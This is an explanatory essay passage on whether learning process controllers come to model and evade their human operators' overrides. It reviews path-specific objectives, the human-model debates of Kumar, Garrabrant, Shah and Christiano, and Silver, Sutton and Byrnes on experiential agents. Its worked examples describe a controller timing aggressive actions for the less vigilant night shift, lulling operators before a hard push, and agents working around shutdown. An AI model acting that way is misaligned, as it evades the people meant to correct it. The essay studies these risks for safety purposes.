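In one example, a program has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points and the long path 1, but a person blocks the short path. A standard program pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate and fixes it at its present value, the program takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, though, it takes the short path.

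For the two-step column, an engineer would have to decide what to treat as delicate. Suppose the engineer chooses the override, and the default action is to hold the steam steady, which never leads to an override. The controller would then calculate the value of the first push as though nobody would override the second. The first push would be worth 5 both by day and at night, so the controller would always push, like Q-learning on executed actions. Unlike Q-learning, it would always push even if the company deducted points for every override, because the deduction would be the same for every action.

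The result is different if only the operators' vigilance is delicate. The day shift still overrides 60% of second pushes and the night shift 10%, so the controller would hold by day and push at night to avoid the day shift's overrides. But it would gain nothing by making that shift less vigilant, for example by behaving cautiously for a week before a hard push. The controller resembles the program that takes the short path when the person is already in the river.

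To calculate Z(ā), engineers must estimate what the operators would have done after an action the controller didn't take. Farquhar and colleagues show that, beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally can't determine such effects, so the calculation needs a simulation or further assumptions. The most thorough option is to simulate the operators under a trusted default policy, but engineers would then have to build a model of the operators to stop the controller from exploiting them. Using a rule for how the delicate part usually changes takes less work, and assuming that it stays the same takes the least.

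Removing the incentive doesn't remove side effects. In a simulated recommendation system, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate. All three options slowed the drift in preferences without much loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15% to the training time. But preferences still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations. Similarly, a controller that runs a column well for months may make its operators less vigilant, even if it has no incentive to.

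### The cost of a controller that ignores overrides

The right measures depend on which kind of learning about operators the engineers want to prevent. Absorbed operator behaviour is the easiest to deal with. Using executed actions and running deliberate tests keeps most of it out of the plant model, tracking keeps it out of the integral, and pausing adaptation helps when an override provides little useful data. Engineers lose little by using these measures, because they only wanted to model the plant.

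Preventing a controller from learning to avoid operators' overrides requires changing how it learns. For a single controller, a neutral learning rule that uses the executed actions may be enough. Several connected controllers may also need to delete the steps where another controller was overridden. If the reward depends on overrides, a path-specific objective is a better fit, though nobody appears to have an easy way to calculate one for a real control room. Simulated experience is suitable only if the plant's simulator is accurate and can keep up with the real plant.

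Learning to predict operators is the hardest kind of learning to prevent without doing harm. Engineers would have to withhold the flag that marks manual control and any comparison between proposed and executed actions, and even then the controller might infer overrides from the plant's response. Withholding this information would also make handbacks worse. A PID controller needs the operator's setting to avoid a sudden jump in its output when it resumes control, and a policy with memory could mistake the results of the operator's actions for its own unless it receives the flag. But with the flag, a clock and a record of its own proposals, a controller has most of what it needs to predict when people will step in.

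It may be acceptable for the controller to predict overrides if it has no reason to act on the predictions. One option is to give the policy the override flag, train it in a simulator where overrides happen at random times, so that acting cautiously can't prevent them, and then freeze its weights. The policy should then resume well after an override without having learned to avoid one. But because its weights are frozen, it will keep proposing 12 tonnes whenever the operator wants 10, so an engineer will have to read the override log, ask the operators why, and add whatever constraint is missing.

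## Whether few people in the domain means no model of people

All these measures assume that a controller can learn about its operators even in a plant where few people appear in the data. Some AI safety researchers hope that AI systems trained in such "human-sparse" domains will mostly not form models of people, and that this will make them safer. These researchers have in mind systems much more powerful than column controllers, but many of their arguments apply to plants too.

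### The case for leaving people out

Kumar and Garrabrant set out this hope in a 2019 post, *Thoughts on Human Models*. Most plans for making a very capable AI system safe involve the system learning what people want from what they say, do or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant wanted researchers to put more effort into approaches that work without such learning.

Kumar and Garrabrant's first argument is that a human audit of an AI system is less independent if the system has a model of people. Suppose a system designs the public transport for a new city, and people check its designs on invented data before using the system. If it has no model of people, a design that looks good to them probably is good, but if it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad design that looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as higher mutual information between the system's outputs and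 human judgement. They compare it to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, so that a high mark is weaker evidence of what the student knows.

Operators audit a column controller in a similar way when they decide which proposals to let through. Suppose 10% of its proposals are unsafe, and operators stop 80% of the unsafe ones and 5% of the safe ones. About 2.3% of the proposals that go through are then unsafe. Now suppose unsafe proposals earn more reward, and the controller learns to make only the unsafe kinds that operators miss. If 10% of its proposals are still unsafe, about 10.5% of those that go through will be unsafe, even though the operators are as careful as before.

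The second argument is that bugs may make a system slightly different from the one its engineers designed, so Kumar and Garrabrant want systems close to the intended one to be safe too. They think a system with an accurate model of people is only a small change away from one that uses the model to manipulate them. In a plant, a programmer might forget to include a penalty for flooding. A controller that models only the column will probably flood it whoever is on duty, and somebody will look for the mistake. A controller that also models its operators might run the column close to flooding only when they are unlikely to step in, so the mistake could last for months.

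Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a detailed enough model of a person might be able to suffer or might pursue goals of its own, but neither concern applies to a timetable of overrides.

They expect the training domain to affect whether an AI develops models of people. They think an AI trained in a program-generated virtual environment is much less likely to do so than one trained on human text and video. A plant simulator built from design information is similar to that virtual environment, but a running plant with operators isn't.

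Kumar and Garrabrant list safely interruptible agents among existing work that doesn't rely on human models. The definition of safe interruptibility doesn't require a human model, since it covers interruptions without describing the people who make them. But a controller may still learn about the people who interrupt it, depending on its learning rule and its log.

### How a plant's task carries information about people

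Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even seemingly independent tasks leak some information about the people who set them. A puzzle, for example, contains information about its designer. A column controller's reward might deduct ten times as much for a tonne of bad product as for a tonne of steam, which reflects what the owners care about. Alarm limits reflect what worried the engineers who chose them. A controller can use these numbers without predicting what anyone will do, so this leak seems fairly harmless.

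Writing down everything that people want is a bigger problem. Kumar and Garrabrant note that explicit instructions usually leave out something people care about, which is one reason researchers want AI systems to learn preferences instead. The BCOOLER team wrote 83 constraints for its cooling controller, and some of them still conflicted. When a plant's instructions leave something out, operators make up for it by overriding the controller, so overrides add information about people that the written task lacks.

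That information is also of the kind that most concerns Kumar and Garrabrant. They distinguish what people want from the procedures people use to judge it, and they use "human models" to mean models of those procedures. Their example is a program that accurately predicts whether people will approve of a described outcome. A learned override rule similarly predicts which steam flows the operator will allow, whether or not they are best for the column. So even a very simple operator model can be a model of human approval.

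They conclude that designers should either model people very well or avoid it completely, depending on whether modelling people is a good idea. A controller that picks up its operators' habits by accident does neither.

### Garrabrant and Shah on oversight

By 2021, when Garrabrant discussed human models with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, he had a different main reason for avoiding them. He thought researchers who inspect a system's internal workings might learn to distinguish reasoning about physics from reasoning about people. He had almost no hope that they could distinguish a system that models people for legitimate reasons from one that is trying to manipulate them. He therefore thought a ban on all reasoning about people would be easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation.

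Shah agreed that some tasks encourage a system to model people more than others do, and he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. He initially argued that the task mattered much more than the source of the training feedback. Garrabrant replied that people who oversee a system's reasoning also give it information about themselves, even when the task has nothing to do with people.

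Shah accepted this and restated it in terms of feedback. Feedback on results, such as whether a calculation was correct, can be fairly independent of people. Feedback on the process that produced those results can't be, because nobody has a standard for good reasoning that doesn't depend on human judgement. He guessed that feedback on the process would multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, but would add only about 1% in a sales system. (He said he had made up the ten.)

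Shah considers this the main argument against avoiding human models. Designers who want a system to learn nothing about people would have to give up overseeing its reasoning, and he believes such oversight could make AI much safer. A system trained only on results might use methods that people would reject if they understood them.

Garrabrant replied that poor oversight and manipulation are different kinds of risk, so researchers should work on both, and that avoiding human models was the more neglected approach. He didn't claim to know which approach was riskier. Shah still wouldn't have put resources into avoiding human models, because he thought it much less likely to work. He also expected it to become more dangerous as systems became more capable, since a system with goals might seek resources and learn about the outside world, quickly including the people in it. Garrabrant said he didn't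 want to rely on the approach forever, and agreed that in a sense it postpones the problem.

Plant controllers learn mostly from results, such as energy use and product quality. An override can be feedback on how the controller acts, because an operator may reject an action before it has had any effect. If the nervous operators who phoned about the Yokkaichi controller had overridden it, they would have been objecting to its methods rather than its product. A controller that learned only from its product and its steam costs would never receive that feedback.

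This supports Shah's point, but a plant has an option that he and Garrabrant didn't discuss. Its engineers can read the objections and change the controller themselves, so the controller doesn't have to be trained on the objections. That works as long as the engineers can keep up with the overrides and understand the reasons for them.

### Hiding facts about people

Christiano (2021), in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans*, considers whether a lack of information about people could change what an AI learns to do. An AI that people train to answer questions could learn to answer honestly, or it could learn to predict what a person would say, which he calls the instrumental policy. Predicting people might be easier to learn. But if the designers hid enough facts about people and the training process, predicting people might become harder, and the AI might learn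 to answer honestly instead.

A column controller could also learn to propose either the steam flow that is best for the column or the highest-earning flow that the operators will accept. If its data made the operators hard to predict, it might learn the first policy.

Christiano rejects the idea for now. An AI's surroundings will almost inevitably reveal something about how people think, since it can learn from the things they make. The answers that people reward in training may also be enough to work out how those people see the world, so hiding other facts wouldn't help. Overrides have the same problem, because each one reveals something about which actions operators reject.

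Christiano also distrusts any method whose safety depends on hiding a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. An engineer who removed the clock from a controller's inputs might find a year later that the controller could infer the shift from the outdoor temperature. Christiano strongly prefers methods that work even if the AI has a good model of people, though he would reconsider hiding information if the other approaches failed.

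A comment under Christiano's post discusses how to measure what a system knows about people. One could train a second program to extract facts about people from the system's internal states, while training the system to make that extraction fail. But the second program might already know those facts, and nobody can repeat the training in many worlds where people are different.

With simulated operators, engineers can repeat the training that way. They could train 100 controllers, each with an operator who steps in at a different, randomly chosen pressure difference. They could then fit the second program to 80 of the controllers and test whether it can identify the operators' thresholds from the internal states of the other 20. Because the thresholds were chosen at random, success would mean that the controllers' internal states contained information about them. The result would apply only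 to that kind of controller and to operators who resemble the simulated ones.

### Agents that learn from their own experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) predict that AI will come to learn mostly from its own interactions with the world. They argue that imitating people can't produce abilities far beyond human ones, and that AI has nearly used up the best human data in fields such as mathematics. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

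Silver and Sutton describe agents that would learn continuously for years, act through machines as well as conversation, and receive rewards based on measurements such as cost, profit or energy use. They mention data-centre cooling as an earlier success of reinforcement learning. A plant controller that keeps learning from its energy meter is a small version of the agents they predict.

They still expect people to appear in the data. They point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, some of it with people. Some rewards would come from people reporting how tired they were or whether a cake tasted good. Users would also set the agent's goals, and their satisfaction would help adjust how it combined its measurements into a reward. Silver and Sutton also suggest that an agent could predict its future conversations with a user when deciding what to do.

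Learning from experience doesn't prevent an agent from modelling people, and Silver and Sutton see benefits in such models. An agent could recognise that its behaviour was worrying or upsetting people, and change it. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that agents acting alone for long periods would by default give people fewer chances to intervene, and may be harder to interpret.

An agent that recognises concern may still respond to it badly. If operators worry when the steam rises quickly, a controller could raise it more slowly, or raise it quickly when they are busy. Both would reduce the signs of concern. Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn to get around faulty hardware. As Langlois and Everitt's whisky and off-switch tasks showed, a learner that does this may also work around the people who supervise it.

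Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably learn this way but disputes that anyone knows how to make it safe. Engineers currently correct a misbehaving agent by switching it off, changing its rewards or training, and trying again. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent can plan well enough to anticipate being switched off and work around it, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. He adds that an agent may understand what people feel without caring about it, just as a hunter can predict an animal's behaviour and still kill it.

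Byrnes predicts a fairly sharp change from useful agents to dangerous ones. In plants, controllers could start steering around operators to some extent much earlier and more gradually. In the two-step column example, a controller learns by trial and error to avoid the day shift, without planning to prevent correction. But Byrnes worries about agents that can devise new ways to escape correction, which this controller couldn't do.

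### Why rare overrides still matter

Overrides make up a small part of a controller's data, probably a few thousand bits a year at most, but each one is unusually informative. If operators override 1% of steps, an override carries 6.6 bits and a step without one carries about 0.014. An override also marks a point where the operator and the controller disagree. If the controller already proposes what the operator would choose, its data shows much less about where the operator would step in.

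Overrides can also account for much of what a controller fails to predict about its reward. Suppose overrides happen at random on 1% of steps and each lowers the reward by 3 points. They add about 0.09 to the variance of the reward. If the plant's unpredictable changes add 1, overrides account for only 8% of the total. If a better plant model reduces the plant's share to 0.04, they account for 69%. As the controller gets better at predicting the plant, it has more to gain from predicting its operators.

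A mathematical result suggests when an agent would have to learn about overrides. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent that can reliably achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment. Somebody could reconstruct this model from the agent's choices alone. If an outcome has probability P after a given action in a given state, the reconstructed probability will be wrong by at most

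√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where n is the largest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence. The failure rate, δ, is how far the agent's chance of success may fall below that of the best possible agent, as a share of the latter.

Suppose n is 51 and δ is 10%. For an outcome with a 1% probability, the error could be as large as 2.1 percentage points, so the agent might not have learned that the outcome ever happens. For an outcome with an 80% probability, the error is at most 8.4 points. Richens and colleagues point out that agents don't need to learn every low-probability event.

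But an override that is rare over a whole year may be very likely in a particular situation. Operators might override 1% of all steps but 80% of proposals for 12 tonnes of steam when the column is close to flooding. The formula uses the 80%. If the state includes the loop's manual mark, an agent that met the theorem's conditions would have to learn roughly how likely the operator was to take over in that situation, however rarely the column came close to flooding.

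Today's plant controllers don't meet those conditions. The theorem assumes the agent observes everything relevant and the environment's probabilities never change, but operators have thoughts that no sensor measures, and they eventually leave. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment, and to less general agents. Both results still concern agents that can pursue many different goals. A controller that only has to hold a column's temperature may do so well without a model of any person.

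### From a threshold to a model of what operators believe

How much a controller could do with an operator model depends on what the model predicts. The table describes three grades.

| What the controller has learned | Example | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold | Operators step in when the pressure difference reaches a certain value | Stay just below that value |
| A timetable of vigilance | The night shift overrides fewer pushes than the day shift | Push at night |
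| A model of what operators notice and believe | Operators distrust a pressure sensor that has just given a false alarm | Predict how they will react to a situation that has never occurred before |

A controller needs more overrides to learn a timetable than to learn a threshold, and it also needs a clock or another clue to who is on duty. A timetable goes out of date when the staff change, so the controller would have to keep learning online or have a memory that lets it adapt to each crew.

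Following a timetable requires very little planning, because the controller only has to act differently at different hours. Changing how vigilant operators are requires much more planning. Suppose a controller could make its operators less watchful by behaving cautiously for a week, and then operate aggressively. A week contains 2,016 five-minute steps. If each step reduces the weight of a future reward by 1%, a reward a week away has about 0.0000002% of the weight of an immediate one, but if each step reduces it by only 0.01%, it keeps 82%. An engineer who lengthens a controller's planning horizon to save energy over a whole week would therefore also make this strategy more attractive.

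Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that optimizes only the immediate result of its next action can be good at its task without a model of its environment. It may still have one, as BCOOLER did.

Training at many sites would help a controller learn how operators differ. At the rate assumed earlier of 88 overrides a year per plant, 50 plants would produce 4,400 a year. More importantly, a controller that had to work with many different crews would benefit from identifying which kind of crew it was working with.

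*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in a simple game. Two players repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and each gained more in any single round by refusing. The researchers trained programs against opponents that followed simple rules, each described by five probabilities. The programs weren't told which opponent they faced, but they learned to infer this from the opponent's moves and adapt within a 100-round game. The researchers argue that training creates no pressure to develop this ability unless the opponents vary.

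An override rule is about as complex as five probabilities, so a controller might learn to recognise crews in the same way, but it would take much longer because overrides are rare. Adapting also made the programs exploitable. When Weis and colleagues froze an adaptable program and trained a new one against it, the new program learned to take an unfair share of the reward. Operators might similarly discover that rejecting a few reasonable proposals at the start of a shift keeps the controller conservative for the rest of it.

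A controller would probably need more than the plant's physical measurements to model what operators believe. Records of which displays operators open and which alarms they acknowledge would help show what they have noticed. Pretraining on human writing could supply much of the other information the controller needs. The training data of a controller built on a language model includes a lot about people, even if the plant is still a human-sparse domain.

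A controller could benefit from some of its operators' beliefs without representing them. If operators don't trust a pressure sensor after rain, the controller's records will show fewer overrides after rain, and it may learn to push the process harder then. With a model of beliefs, the controller might also predict that operators would distrust a newly installed sensor until it proved reliable, even before any overrides showed this.

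A controller might also choose actions that affect what operators notice. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024) cites experiments in which training on human feedback taught language models to mislead people. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, notes that earlier theories of AI systems disabling their off switches assumed that people know everything the AI knows, and it studies the more realistic case in which they know less. Plant operators usually know less than a controller because they can't watch every measurement it receives.

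### When a crude model is enough

A simple operator model may be harmless. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about a good psychological model of people, which a system could use to predict their mistakes. A threshold for the pressure difference is far from such a model. A controller that stays below the threshold may be doing what the operators want, and an engineer can find the threshold by plotting the controller's proposals against the pressure.

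But a controller can avoid correction without modeling operators' psychology. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that a model needs to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. To avoid overrides, a controller may need only each shift's override rate. Suppose it makes 100 pushes a month, half by day and half at night, and the day shift overrides 60% of them and the night shift 10%. If the controller learns to make all 100 pushes at night, overrides fall from 35 to 10, and 90 pushes go through instead of 65. An engineer who counted overrides would conclude that the controller had improved.

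The two cases differ mostly in supervision. If every shift overrode the same pushes, the controller could avoid overrides only by giving up those pushes. A company could therefore reduce the danger of a crude model by giving all crews the same limits and enough staff to enforce them. Engineers should also check what the controller proposes when nobody objects, because fewer overrides could mean that it has learned which crew is least attentive.

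Consistent supervision wouldn't protect a plant against a controller that could predict what every crew overlooks. It would also help little if all the operators made the same mistake, because the controller would learn to satisfy their mistaken judgement. Kumar and Garrabrant's argument for independent audits is strongest in these cases. The plant would need some checks that don't depend on the operators' judgement, such as laboratory tests of the product or an automatic trip set from the column's design.

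### A plant without overrides

A company could avoid all of this by training a controller where nobody overrides it, but then nobody would be correcting it. In the earlier flooding example, removing the operator would make floods about four times as likely when the controller proposes 12 tonnes.

A simulated flood does no damage, so engineers can leave operators out of training and bring them back when the controller runs the plant. If the engineers also freeze the controller and give it no memory, operators can supervise it without teaching it about themselves, which avoids much of Shah's dilemma. The ENEOS controller apparently comes close to this arrangement, although its simulator may contain traces of the operators' old habits.

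A controller can still take in some information about operators when engineers choose which version to install. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this problem for any system that people audit and then debug, but expect the effect to be weaker than when the system itself optimises for approval. In a plant it could be very weak. For example, an engineer who picks the operators' favourite of eight finished versions adds at most three bits of information about what they like.

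This arrangement can't be used for the agents Silver and Sutton describe, because those agents never stop learning. Anyone who corrected such an agent would become part of its experience. Keeping it in a domain with few people wouldn't be enough, so its designers would have to rely on its learning rule, its rewards and the quality of its supervision.
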